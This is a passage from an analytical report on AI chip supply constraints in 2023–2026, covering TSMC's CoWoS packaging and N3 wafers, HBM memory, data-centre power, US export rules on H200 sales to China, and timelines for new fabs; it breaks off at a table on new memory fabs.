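All three totals allow for the manufacturing lags. For logic, Epoch AI does this by adding a third of 2024's production to two thirds of 2025's.

Many of these quantities are uncertain, so Epoch AI estimates the shares with a Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch AI gives each uncertain quantity, such as a yield or a wafer price, a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. The simulation then calculates the shares many times, each time using a random value for each of these quantities, with values near the most likely one drawn more often. Epoch AI reports the median result and a range that contains 90 per cent of the results.

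That range covers only the errors that Epoch AI allowed for. The simulation picks each value independently, but real errors can be correlated. For example, if analysts have overestimated yields on several chips, all of those chips used more wafers than estimated. Epoch AI also notes that companies don't report sales by accelerator model, publish their yields or say exactly what their inventories contain, and no simulation can fill those gaps.

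### Specialised inputs always have high shares

Accelerators use almost all HBM, so their share of HBM sales would exceed 90 per cent even in a glut. Suppose memory makers sell 100 stacks and 95 go into accelerators. The next year they could make 200, but customers want only 120, of which 114 go into accelerators. The share is still 95 per cent, although 40 per cent of the capacity is idle.

Epoch AI's HBM figure has this weakness because it is a share of sales. The CoWoS figure is more informative because it is a share of capacity, so idle lines would lower it. If four companies really used over 90 per cent of the capacity, the lines were nearly full.

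The result depends on the capacity estimate, though. If the four designers used 550,000 CoWoS wafers, their share is 92 per cent of 600,000 but only 79 per cent of 700,000. The capacity estimates also seem to cover TSMC alone. If so, packages made by OSATs would count as use but not as capacity, making the share too high.

Stockpiling can also make an input look scarcer than it is, because Epoch AI counts an increase in stock as use. If Nvidia bought $3 billion more HBM than it needed in 2025, its share of the HBM market would rise by more than nine percentage points.

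Accelerators used only 12 per cent of logic wafers, so TSMC could have redirected capacity to them from other customers, even if phone and PC makers were filling every other line. Doubling the wafers for accelerators would have taken about 14 per cent of other customers' supply. Doubling their CoWoS packaging would have required almost twice as many packaging lines, because hardly any of that capacity went to other customers. The shares are therefore better evidence of which input TSMC could reallocate than of which one was short.

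### Is 12 per cent the right figure?

TSMC said in January 2026 that accelerators had brought in a high-teens percentage of its total 2025 revenue, which includes older nodes and packaging. Epoch AI's lower figure of 12 per cent is a share of the world's 3-to-5-nanometre wafers, so the two are not directly comparable.

TSMC's revenue gives a rough estimate of accelerators' share of leading-edge wafer revenue. If "high teens" means 18 per cent, accelerators brought in about $22 billion of TSMC's $122 billion. Advanced packaging made up slightly over 10 per cent of revenue, or about $12 billion, and most of that was probably for accelerators. If their share of packaging revenue was 80 to 100 per cent, subtracting it leaves $10 billion to $12 billion for accelerator wafers. N3 and N5 together accounted for 60 per cent of wafer revenue, or about $62 billion if wafers again made up 85 per cent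 of the total. Accelerators would then have accounted for 16 to 20 per cent of TSMC's leading-edge wafer revenue, and 14 to 18 per cent of the world's if other foundries make a tenth of advanced wafers.

Timing explains some of the remaining difference. Epoch AI's logic wafers date from as early as September 2024, when accelerator orders were smaller. TSMC's accelerator revenue also includes HBM controllers and some dies on older nodes. A larger uncertainty is that TSMC didn't specify whether this revenue includes packaging. If it doesn't, accelerators accounted for about 35 per cent of leading-edge revenue, and timing could hardly explain such a large gap.

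So 12 per cent is more likely to be too low than too high. Even 35 per cent would be far below the shares for CoWoS and HBM, so the contrast that Epoch AI found would still hold.

### Better signs of a bottleneck

Other evidence can show more directly whether an input is limiting production.

| Evidence | What to expect if an input is the limit | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Buyers pay much more for extra supply | Some suppliers hold prices down |
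| Idle capacity | Lines for this input are full and others have room | Suppliers match their lines to the scarcest input |
| Stocks | Buyers run out of this input and accumulate the others | Buyers hoard, and export bans leave chips unsold |
| Expansion | Accelerator output rises soon after supply of this input does | Suppliers often expand all the inputs together |

Prices are weak evidence of which input is limiting output. Morales (2026) reports that TSMC CEO C.C. Wei promised shareholders in June to keep prices stable, so a modest wafer price doesn't mean that wafers are plentiful. HBM prices are rising steeply, but the high profits on ordinary DRAM would have pushed them up even if accelerator designers had enough HBM.

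The public evidence on idle capacity and stocks is thin. Nvidia, for example, doesn't say how many bare dies it holds.

TSMC's average CoWoS capacity roughly doubled in 2025. Its advanced packaging revenue rose from about 8 per cent of company revenue in 2024 to slightly over 10 per cent in 2025, which means it grew by about 70 per cent, from $7 billion to over $12 billion. CoWoS revenue probably grew faster, since advanced packaging also includes slower-growing packaging for phones. TSMC evidently sold most of its new capacity, so customers must have had enough logic dies and memory to use it. This supports Epoch AI's conclusion about CoWoS better than the shares do, although supplies of HBM and logic were also growing.

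### From 2023 to late 2026

| Period | Likely limit | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CoWoS | TSMC's chairman named it | Hardly any |
| 2024 | CoWoS, with HBM also tight | Capacity more than doubled and was still short | A fault in Blackwell also delayed output |
| 2025 | CoWoS, and HBM for some buyers | Nearly full lines, and fast growth in packaging revenue | Evidence for HBM is mostly sellouts |
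| Early 2026 | N3 wafers, then memory | TSMC in January, SemiAnalysis in March | The wafer figures come from private models |
| Mid-2026 | N3 wafers and CoWoS | TSMC in July | Sources disagree about CoWoS |
| Late 2026 | N3 wafers, with HBM limiting plans for 2027 | TSMC's October call, and customers choosing shorter HBM stacks | The CoWoS gap may not have closed |

The evidence that CoWoS limited output is strongest for 2023. Orders for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs jumped after the release of ChatGPT. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told reporters that the shortage was of CoWoS capacity, not of AI chips, and that TSMC could meet about 80 per cent of its customers' needs. He expected the shortage to ease within about a year and a half. Leading-edge wafers were easier to get because phones and PCs were selling badly.

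The shortage outlasted Liu's forecast. HBM was also in short supply in 2024. In May of that year, SK hynix said it had sold all of its 2024 output and nearly all of its 2025 output. Nvidia had a separate problem with Blackwell. In August 2024, it disclosed that it had changed one of the chip's masks, the plates that carry its pattern, to improve yield. More packaging capacity could not have made the corrected chip available sooner.

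CoWoS was still short in late 2025. A machine-generated summary of TSMC's October call, on the brokerage website Futu, lists tight packaging capacity among the company's risks. The HBM shortage was less uniform. According to Korean press reports, Samsung's twelve-layer HBM3E passed Nvidia's tests only around September 2025. Until then, Samsung could have had memory to sell while Nvidia was short of stacks that met its requirements.

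By January 2026 TSMC was emphasising wafers as the constraint. On a call that month, Wei relayed a remark about "silicon from TSMC", which could have meant wafers or packaging, but he later said on the same call that "the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply". That fits the crowding on N3, where Trainium3 and then Rubin joined Google's TPUs.

Memory probably became a more important limit on output during the year, but mostly for future products. Nvidia and other customers would have little reason to consider shorter stacks, which give each chip less memory, unless they expected HBM to run short. By contrast, TSMC still described a large shortage of its own capacity on its October call.

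### Was CoWoS still a limit in 2026?

In March, Chiam and colleagues called wafer production "the dominant bottleneck" and described CoWoS as tight but easing. On TSMC's July call, Wei told analysts packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Wei didn't say that packaging was the only limit, and he described the shortage of leading-edge wafers as "very big" on the same call. Chiam and colleagues didn't say that CoWoS was plentiful.

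Conditions could also have changed between March and July. TSMC sizes its CoWoS lines to match the N3 wafers it expects to make. By July, it had considerably raised the revenue forecast it gave in January. If N3 output also exceeded the plan, packaging lines built for that plan would have been too small. Fab engineers can gain some wafers within weeks, but new packaging equipment takes months to arrive.

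Different inputs could also limit different products. Blackwell needs CoWoS but not N3 wafers, while Rubin needs both. Suppose Nvidia has N3 dies for 100,000 Rubins, N5-family dies for 150,000 Blackwells and CoWoS capacity for 180,000 packages of either kind. It makes 100,000 Rubins and uses the remaining CoWoS capacity for 80,000 Blackwells.

| Change | Rubin | Blackwell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
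| None | 100,000 | 80,000 | 180,000 |
| 10% more N3 dies | 110,000 | 70,000 | 180,000 |
| 10% more CoWoS | 100,000 | 98,000 | 198,000 |

With more N3 dies, Nvidia could package Rubins in place of some Blackwells, which would add computing power but not increase the number of packages. More CoWoS capacity would increase that number, but the extra packages would all be Blackwells. In this situation N3 supply limits Rubin output and CoWoS capacity limits total output, so both sources would be right. The reported delay to Rubin makes this situation more likely, because Nvidia would have more Blackwells to package in the meantime.

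Wei's welcome for Intel's rival packaging supports the same conclusion, because outside packaging can help TSMC sell more wafers only if TSMC has, or soon will have, wafers that its customers can't get packaged. If N3 is already sold out, outside packaging can't increase its sales, so Wei may have been thinking of N5-family chips or of future output. The remark could also have been a polite way to play down a competitor.

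Rough arithmetic suggests that logic wafers and packaging were close to balance. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 400,000 logic wafers and 550,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or roughly three logic wafers for every four CoWoS wafers. At that ratio, the 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month that TSMC may reach by the end of 2026 would need about 95,000 logic wafers. If AI products get 60 per cent of roughly 175,000 N3 wafers a month, that is 105,000. Some of those go to CPUs and network chips, but the figure excludes the N5-family wafers used for Blackwell.

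If OSATs have added 55,000 CoWoS wafers a month, as institutional investors expected, the same ratio implies a need for about 135,000 logic wafers, and logic looks like the tighter input. The ratio also changes as packages get larger. These figures are far too rough to show whether logic wafers or CoWoS capacity was scarcer in any one month, but they make it unlikely that TSMC's customers could have increased output much in late 2026 with more of only one.

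### Are chips waiting for electricity?

Some people in the industry argue that the real limit is electricity or finished data-centre space rather than chips. The best evidence comes from Microsoft, which buys the chips. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview in late 2025 that a company in Microsoft's position could have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that Microsoft already had this problem. It lacked warm shells, the industry's term for finished buildings with power and cooling. Nadella didn't say how many chips were waiting.

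Data centre construction also appears to be behind schedule. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) repeats a June report that developers had started building only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026. A large site where construction hadn't started by June will almost certainly not open that year, and chips meant for it will have to wait or go elsewhere. But developers announce more projects than they build, and a late building doesn't leave chips idle if its owner hasn't received them yet.

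A lack of electricity doesn't directly reduce the number of accelerators that factories make. A GPU sitting in a warehouse took as much silicon, packaging and memory to make as one in service. A power shortage limits production only if it leads customers to order fewer chips, and there was little sign of that in October 2026. Wei said customers were still raising their requests, according to 郑, and TSMC expected fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion, about 14 per cent more than in the third quarter.

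Rental prices suggest that new chips were scarce too. Chiam and colleagues found in March that on-demand GPU rental prices were still rising, even for Hoppers, which were almost two generations old. If operators had lacked power but had plenty of new chips, they could have replaced their Hoppers with Blackwells, which do more work per unit of electricity. But replacing servers takes time and money, so some operators might have kept their Hoppers even with new chips available.

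TSMC's answer changed during 2026. In January an analyst asked whether power would hold back AI data centres. Wei said cloud companies had told TSMC that they started working on their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC should concentrate on its chips. TSMC had also looked into supplies of turbines, nuclear plants, server racks and cooling systems. When asked again later in the call, Wei said power was not the bottleneck, but added "Not yet."

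Wei was less reassuring by June. *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers* (Chen, 2026) reports that he named power as a bottleneck alongside chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers. He still accepted that TSMC was short of capacity. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck".

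In October TSMC said it had sent its own teams to check construction and power at US data centres. According to 张's transcript of the call, Wei said the feedback was good and the cloud companies were well prepared. 박 reports that TSMC had already accounted for power when it estimated that demand exceeds supply.

The October answer is more convincing than the January one, which relied heavily on companies that wanted more chips. TSMC has an incentive to reassure investors, but it also has good reason to check carefully, because its fabs would be left half-empty if its customers ran out of places to put their chips. Still, it published no figures from the visits, and its teams looked only at the United States. The evidence suggests that chips limited the industry as a whole in 2026, while power limited some buyers. Power could become a much larger problem in 2027, when TSMC's customers will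 have more chips to install.

### How companies can face different limits at once

Nadella and Wei can both be right, because spare power at one company doesn't help another that lacks the power to run its chips. Suppose two cloud companies have the following supplies.

| | Chips delivered | Chips it can power | Chips running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Company B | 60,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
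| Both | 160,000 | 170,000 | 130,000 |

Companies A and B together have power for more chips than they own, but 30,000 of A's chips are idle. A would say the bottleneck is power, and B would say it is TSMC's output. If A could install its idle chips in B's buildings, all 160,000 chips would run, and the two companies together would be short of chips. But A might first have to negotiate a lease, move its data and adapt B's cooling, which could take longer than waiting for its own building.

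Chip designers can also run short of different inputs. Google and Amazon can have Intel package some of their chips, so a CoWoS shortage may affect them less than it affects Nvidia, but they still need N3 wafers. AMD's MI400 needs N2 wafers for its compute dies, so extra N3 capacity would help only with its supporting dies. Nvidia has signed very large supply contracts, but it has asked for faster HBM than the industry standard requires, and some of the stacks it could not use might have suited another designer.

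Contracts add to these differences. A start-up without reserved memory could be short of HBM while Nvidia had some in stock. Published industry-wide figures don't show this, because Nvidia's surplus offsets the start-up's shortage.

Even within one company, the limiting input depends on which chips are involved. In December 2026, a cloud company is looking for power for the accelerators now arriving. The packages TSMC is assembling for it will ship in about February, and its new logic wafers will reach it as finished accelerators in about April. A manager who needs electricity now and one ordering wafers for the spring can therefore face different bottlenecks at the same time.

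## Does a chip made for one buyer mean one fewer for another?

Because companies run short of different inputs, an extra chip for one of them doesn't always cost another a chip. It does if three conditions hold:

- Both products need the same input, and that input limits output of the product the other buyer wants.
- The factory can switch the capacity between the two products soon enough to matter.
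- The capacity would not otherwise have stood idle.

Suppose the bakery from the earlier example also makes bread rolls. If it is short of cake boxes, cancelling the rolls frees the oven but produces no extra cakes. If it is short of oven time, cancelling the rolls lets it bake more cakes, unless it bakes the rolls at night when the oven would otherwise be empty.

### Phones

Phone processors and accelerators both use N3 wafers, and TSMC can switch wafers between them. Chiam and colleagues estimated how many accelerators TSMC could make by reallocating some of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for phones in 2026. The table adds the implied output per wafer and, in brackets, the range that rounding allows.

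| Phone wafers moved | Extra Rubin GPUs | Rubins per wafer | Or extra TPU v7s | TPUs per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (21,850) | 0.1 million | 4.6 (2.3–6.9) | 0.3 million | 13.7 (11.4–16.0) |
| 25% (109,250) | 0.7 million | 6.4 (5.9–6.9) | 1.5 million | 13.7 (13.3–14.2) |

These figures are lower than die geometry suggests. Rubin and TPU v7 each have two large compute dies. If 64 dies fit on a wafer and 60 per cent are usable, as in the earlier examples, one wafer supplies about 19 packages. The Rubin estimate is only a third of that. Defects alone can hardly explain the gap, because that would mean only one die in five was usable.

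Timing might explain the TPU figure. An accelerator ships about 16 weeks after its logic wafer, so wafers from the last 16 weeks of 2026 can't become accelerators that ship that year. Excluding those wafers reduces the 19 packages to about 13.

Rubin also needs N3 wafers for the CPUs, switches and optical signal processors in its racks. If each GPU's share of these chips takes up as much wafer area as one more large die, the figure drops from 13 to about nine. If the base dies of its HBM4 were also made on N3, it would drop to about seven, and poor early yields could account for the rest. TPUs need fewer of these extra chips because they connect directly to one another instead of through switch chips. This explanation is a guess, but it fits both products.

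At 6.4 Rubins per wafer, each GPU takes the place of about 90 phone processors of 100 mm². As Chiam and colleagues point out, the GPUs need memory and packaging as well as wafers. An extra 0.7 million Rubins would use 5.6 million HBM stacks, or nearly 5 per cent of the HBM that Chiam and colleagues expected the industry to need in 2026. They would also need about 58,000 CoWoS wafers if twelve packages fit on each, or about 5 per cent of the year's supply.

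It is less clear that phone buyers would lose anything. In March, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had placed orders that assumed phone sales would grow slightly, but Chiam and colleagues already saw signs that sales would fall by more than 10 per cent. If phone makers cancel wafers because they expect to sell fewer phones, TSMC can give those wafers to Nvidia without depriving anyone of a phone.

Some phone makers probably did lose wafers they wanted, though. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC was clearly giving AI customers priority. They expected companies short of N3 wafers to sell older chips for longer or move straight to N2.

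### Phone and PC memory

Chiam and colleagues expected phone sales to fall mainly because memory was getting more expensive. AI demand can therefore reduce phone sales even when TSMC has enough wafers for phone processors.

They also estimated how much DRAM would become available if consumer device shipments fell. The last column converts this into Rubin GPUs, assuming that HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit.

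| Fall in consumer shipments | DRAM freed | Share of 2026 DRAM demand | Rubin GPUs it could equip with HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 billion GB | 3% | 1.6 million |
| 25% | 3.5 billion GB | 7% | 4.0 million |
| 50% | 6.9 billion GB | 14% | 8.0 million |

The GPU figures are upper limits because memory makers may not have enough stacking equipment and base dies, and because the figures exclude the ordinary memory beside each CPU. Including that memory, at the full 768 GB per GPU, would reduce the 1.6 million to about 850,000.

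Chiam and colleagues expected consumer shipments to fall by 10 to 15 per cent in 2026. They thought memory makers had already planned for this, so only a deeper fall would provide more HBM than planned.

Memory makers could sell the same DRAM to cloud companies instead, so they did not need to wait for consumer demand to fall. *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份* (鲍, August 2026) relayed a DIGITIMES report that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had allocated all of their 2027 DRAM and HBM capacity. Buyers typically received 60 to 70 per cent of what they wanted, and phone and PC makers were due to get noticeably less DRAM in 2027 than in 2026. The public summary of the original article, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026), is more cautious and says that manufacturers had completed much of their negotiations.

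鲍 also quotes the chairman of ADATA, a Taiwanese company that sells memory modules, as saying that HBM and AI servers would take about 70 per cent of DRAM capacity in 2027. ADATA has an interest in persuading its customers to buy early. But if he is even roughly right, most of the memory that AI takes from phones and PCs is ordinary server memory, because HBM probably used less than 30 per cent of DRAM wafers in 2026.

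Makers of consumer electronics were already struggling to absorb the cost of memory. 鲍 says memory prices multiplied in 2026 and expects them to rise by less in 2027.

Gaming graphics cards are an unusually direct example, because Nvidia sells both the cards and AI accelerators. According to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Nvidia reportedly cancelled all new gaming GPUs for 2026, after releasing at least one every year for almost three decades. It was also expected to cut production of some existing models by 30 to 40 per cent to free memory for AI chips.

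All three conditions hold for memory. Phones, PCs and AI servers use DRAM from the same wafers, manufacturers can shift output among these uses, and the wafers would not otherwise go unused. Phone and PC makers can sometimes avoid the shortage by finding another supplier. IFP notes that American PC companies were considering buying ordinary DRAM from China's CXMT.

### The dispute over sales to China

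US politicians have argued over the same question about exports. Supporters of limits on chip sales to China say China-bound accelerators use wafers, memory and packaging that could serve American buyers. Nvidia says sales to China don't reduce American supply.

In 2025 some members of Congress proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over buyers in China and other countries under US arms restrictions. Tom's Hardware reported that a company seeking an export licence would have had to confirm that US customers did not want the chips, that it had no backlog of US orders, and that the export would neither delay US deliveries nor harm American companies operating abroad. Backers said the bill would put domestic orders first and secure supply chains, according to Gizmodo. Stocktwits' *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that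 Microsoft and Amazon supported it. Both buy Nvidia's GPUs and could have gained from the priority.

Nvidia said at an industry forum covered by Gizmodo that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the GAIN AI Act addressed "a problem that does not exist". In a statement published in Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?*, it added that foreign sales expand the market for American businesses. It also denied a claim, reported by Tom's Hardware, that making the H20, a slower Hopper GPU designed for China, had reduced its supply of H100s, H200s or Blackwells.

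Two think tanks also opposed the bill. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argues that American buyers faced no shortage. It quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. That forecast held up poorly, since six months later TSMC was calling its own wafer supply the bottleneck.

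Brookings makes the better objection that a backlog can develop for reasons outside a chip company's control. So a backlog alone doesn't show that exports are the cause. If a design fault delays Rubin, for example, Nvidia will have a backlog of American orders, but stopping exports of an older GPU won't fix the fault.

Congress left the proposal out of its annual defence bill in December 2025.

#### The supply test in the H200 rule

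A similar test became part of US export policy a month later. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The Bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. Applicants have to certify, with supporting data, that:

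- the exports won't delay existing or new US orders for any of their advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times
- the exports won't divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States
- exports of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed half of the amount shipped to US users, measured by processing power.

IFP estimates that the 50 per cent cap allows Nvidia to export about 790,000 H200s, and that the limit for both chips together is probably no more than a million.

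The requirement on foundry capacity could be very strict. IFP notes that US export rules define advanced chips by how they are made rather than what they do, so the category includes phone processors and server CPUs. If TSMC's leading-edge lines are full, almost any new H200 production could take wafers from a chip that a US buyer wants. The requirement doesn't cover memory, though, so an H200 that uses scarce HBM would break the rule only if it delayed a US order.

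The rule also doesn't explain how officials should measure diversion. Nvidia knows its own orders, but only TSMC and the memory makers know what they would otherwise produce with that capacity. The Bureau can check an applicant's claims by any method it likes, but it isn't clear how thoroughly it has done so. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

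### Would fewer H200s mean more Blackwells?

The H20 and H200 share some inputs with current accelerators, but the match is far from complete.

| Chip | Process | Memory | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 4N | HBM3 in the original version | CoWoS-S |
| Nvidia H200 | 4N | Six 8-layer HBM3E stacks | CoWoS-S |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4NP | Eight 8-layer HBM3E stacks | CoWoS-L |
| Nvidia Rubin | N3P | Eight 12-layer HBM4 stacks | CoWoS-L |
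| Google TPU v7 | N3E | 8-layer HBM3E stacks | CoWoS-S |
| Amazon Trainium3 | N3P | 12-layer HBM3E stacks | CoWoS-R |

IFP distinguishes between chips that need an identical part and chips that only share factory equipment. The H200 and B200 use the same type of memory stack, so Nvidia can move stacks from one to the other without asking its suppliers to change anything. The H200 and Rubin compete less directly. SK hynix and Micron make DRAM dies for HBM3E and HBM4 on the same processes, and TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre nodes share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools. But the suppliers have to change their production plans before a cut in H200 production can allow Nvidia to produce more Rubins.

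IFP bases its main estimate on memory. An H200 has six stacks of HBM and a B200 has eight, so the HBM in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. Because a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H200, IFP calculates that the United States loses 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains. IFP calls this a maximum because it assumes memory makers can't supply any more HBM3E.

The estimate also holds only if Nvidia has all the other parts for those B200s. A B200 has two logic dies, each about as large as the single logic die in an H200.

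| What 100,000 fewer H200s would free | B200s it could supply |
|---|---|
| 600,000 HBM3E stacks | 75,000 |
| Wafers for 100,000 large logic dies | About 50,000 |
| CoWoS-S packaging, mostly at Amkor | Few at short notice |

If Nvidia had spare logic dies, the memory from cancelled H200s would be enough for 75,000 extra B200s. If it was also short of logic wafers, it could make only about 50,000, and the American loss would be about 1.1 times China's gain instead of 1.7 times. If CoWoS-L packaging was the limit on Blackwell output, as it may have been in mid-2026, cancelling H200s would add few B200s until someone converted the packaging lines.

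IFP argues that diversion was almost certain because wafers, memory and packaging were all scarce in 2026. But scarcity alone doesn't establish this, because making fewer H200s allows more Blackwells only if it frees whatever Blackwell production is short of. Freeing Amkor's packaging lines probably wouldn't do that.

Nvidia's decisions are better evidence for IFP's case. The company made about 250,000 new H200s in early 2026. In March, while it waited for Chinese import approvals, it reportedly stopped production and moved the capacity to Rubin. TSMC can't turn a 4N wafer into a Rubin wafer, so Rubin production may not have benefited for months. The decision still suggests that the two products shared some limited resource. Later that month, Nvidia said it was restarting H200 production.

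Making those 250,000 H200s would reduce B200 production by at most about 190,000 chips, according to IFP's memory calculation. The logic calculation gives 125,000. IFP puts Nvidia's reported backlog at 3.6 million Blackwells in late 2025, so the loss would be 3 to 5 per cent of the backlog.

Americans would not necessarily bear the whole shortfall. If Nvidia makes H200s within its existing allocation, its Blackwell and Rubin customers wait longer. If it gets extra capacity from TSMC, Google could lose TPUs or Apple could lose phone processors, as IFP acknowledges.

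#### Chips already in stock

Selling finished chips uses no factory capacity. IFP found only weak evidence that American buyers wanted the roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia had in stock at the end of 2025. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell.

Rental prices suggest more interest in H200s. The typical hourly price rose from about $3.20 at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later. Nvidia was reportedly offering H200s to China for about $27,000 each, less than the $30,000 to $34,000 that American buyers saw online. Some customers, though, could buy them for as little as $17,000. An American company that wanted H200s at $27,000 but couldn't get that price would have lost out to a Chinese buyer. Only Nvidia's private order records could show whether any such company existed.

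Nvidia's denial about the H20 is convincing for the chips that export restrictions had left in stock in 2025, because selling them could not have reduced the supply of anything else. It is less convincing for the H20s that Nvidia was still making in 2024, which used the same logic process and packaging as the H100 and H200 at a time when CoWoS was short and Hopper sales were near their peak.

### Where the H200s went

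Few H200s reached China for most of 2026. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's US licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

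Nvidia stopped shipping licensed AI chips to China in November. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion it earned from data centres. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips.

Around 600,000 more H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Many probably came from Nvidia's old stock. Any that Nvidia made in 2026 used scarce memory and logic wafers without yet giving anyone more computing power.

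Sales of newer chips outside China may matter more for American supply. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that on 16 November the US government barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue the following year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said the rules would not reduce overall revenue, because customers were already waiting for Vera Rubin and other new products.

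Kress's answer is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's claim that foreign sales deprive American customers of nothing. If other customers can buy all the chips from the lost sales, the foreign orders must have been keeping them waiting. A Blackwell or Rubin chip ordered for a data centre in Malaysia uses the same parts as one for Texas, so Nvidia can redirect it without changing production. However, the next customer in the queue may not be American.

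## How fast can supply grow?

Sending a GPU to Texas instead of Malaysia changes which buyer waits, but shortening the wait for all buyers requires more production. TSMC and the memory makers can still get some additional output from existing lines. Larger increases require new buildings, and those started in 2026 will mostly add output from 2028 onward.

### From empty land to working chips

The durations in this table are rough, and some steps overlap.

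| Step | Typical time | Why it takes so long |
|---|---|---|
| Land, permits and utilities | Months to several years | A fab needs large, steady supplies of power and water |
| Building | 1–2 years | Heavy foundations have to damp vibration |
| Cleanroom | 6–12 months | Crews install air filters and piping for gases and chemicals |
| First tools | 4–12 months | Engineers connect and calibrate each machine |
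| Qualification | 3–9 months | A test wafer takes about three months to go through a leading-edge line |
| Rising yield and volume | 6–18 months | Engineers find defects, fix them and add more tools |

The first step, preparing the site, varies most in length. SK hynix chose Yongin, south of Seoul, for a group of fabs in 2019, but disputes over land and water delayed the project for years. The company broke ground on the first fab in February 2025 and plans to complete it in May 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Breaks Ground on Phase 1 Fab at Yongin Cluster*.

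SK hynix's M15X fab in Cheongju shows how quickly the later steps can go. The company approved the project in April 2024, at a cost of more than 20 trillion won. The cleanroom opened and the first tools arrived in October 2025, The Asia Business Daily (2025) reported. Reuters' *Exclusive-SK Hynix speeds up new chip fab opening to meet memory demand* (2026) gives February 2026 as the planned date for the first wafers. If M15X reaches full capacity at the end of 2026, as planned, the project will have taken about 32 months from approval. It had a head start, because SK hynix first announced the fab in 2022 and then postponed it when memory prices collapsed.

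A fab can take more than a year to start volume production after its building is finished. TSMC's second fab in Arizona was already complete in January 2026, according to a copy of its earnings call on SemiWiki, but volume production will start only in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC announced the fab in December 2022 and originally expected production to start in 2026.

How soon a year's spending increases supply depends on what the money buys. Tools for an existing cleanroom can add output within about a year, while a new building takes two or three years. TSMC said on its January call that its 2026 budget would help supply a little in 2027 but was mainly meant to increase it in 2028 and 2029.

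### TSMC's new fabs

These are the dates TSMC gave in October 2026, as reported by 张.

| Site | Process | Position in October 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first new fab | N3 | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | N3 | Installing tools | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new fab | N3 | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | N3 | On schedule | 2028 |
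| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | N2 family | Already producing | Annual capacity to more than double in 2027 |

The second Tainan fab is due less than two years after its announcement. TSMC probably had the site ready and may have started some of the work before the announcement, so this timeline isn't a good guide to how fast it can build a fab from scratch.

The N2 figure partly reflects growth that has already happened. Suppose N2 capacity rose steadily from 30,000 to 100,000 wafers a month during 2026. The average would be 65,000, so staying at 100,000 throughout 2027 would raise annual capacity by 54 per cent. TSMC would need new lines only for the rest of the increase.

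TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction worldwide. Over the next several years, it plans 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and another five or six abroad. It hasn't said how many wafers any of these fabs will make. In the past, its total capacity grew by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박. That figure includes old processes, which TSMC is hardly expanding, so leading-edge capacity grew faster.

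In July TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It allocated 70 to 80 per cent, or about $42 billion to $51 billion, to advanced processes, about 10 per cent to specialty processes, and the remaining 10 to 20 per cent to packaging, testing and mask making. The midpoint of the budget is 52 per cent above its 2025 spending, but capacity will grow by less because N2 lines and overseas fabs cost more per wafer.

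TSMC hasn't published a budget for 2027. Analysts forecast $75 billion on average, according to 张, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. Most of that money, too, would affect supply in 2028 or later.

TSMC has set no timetable for its largest announced expansion. In July it added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. C.C. Wei said the new money would probably pay for four or more additional fabs, including packaging plants, but that the schedule would depend on the market.

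### New memory fabs

| Company and site | Stage | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
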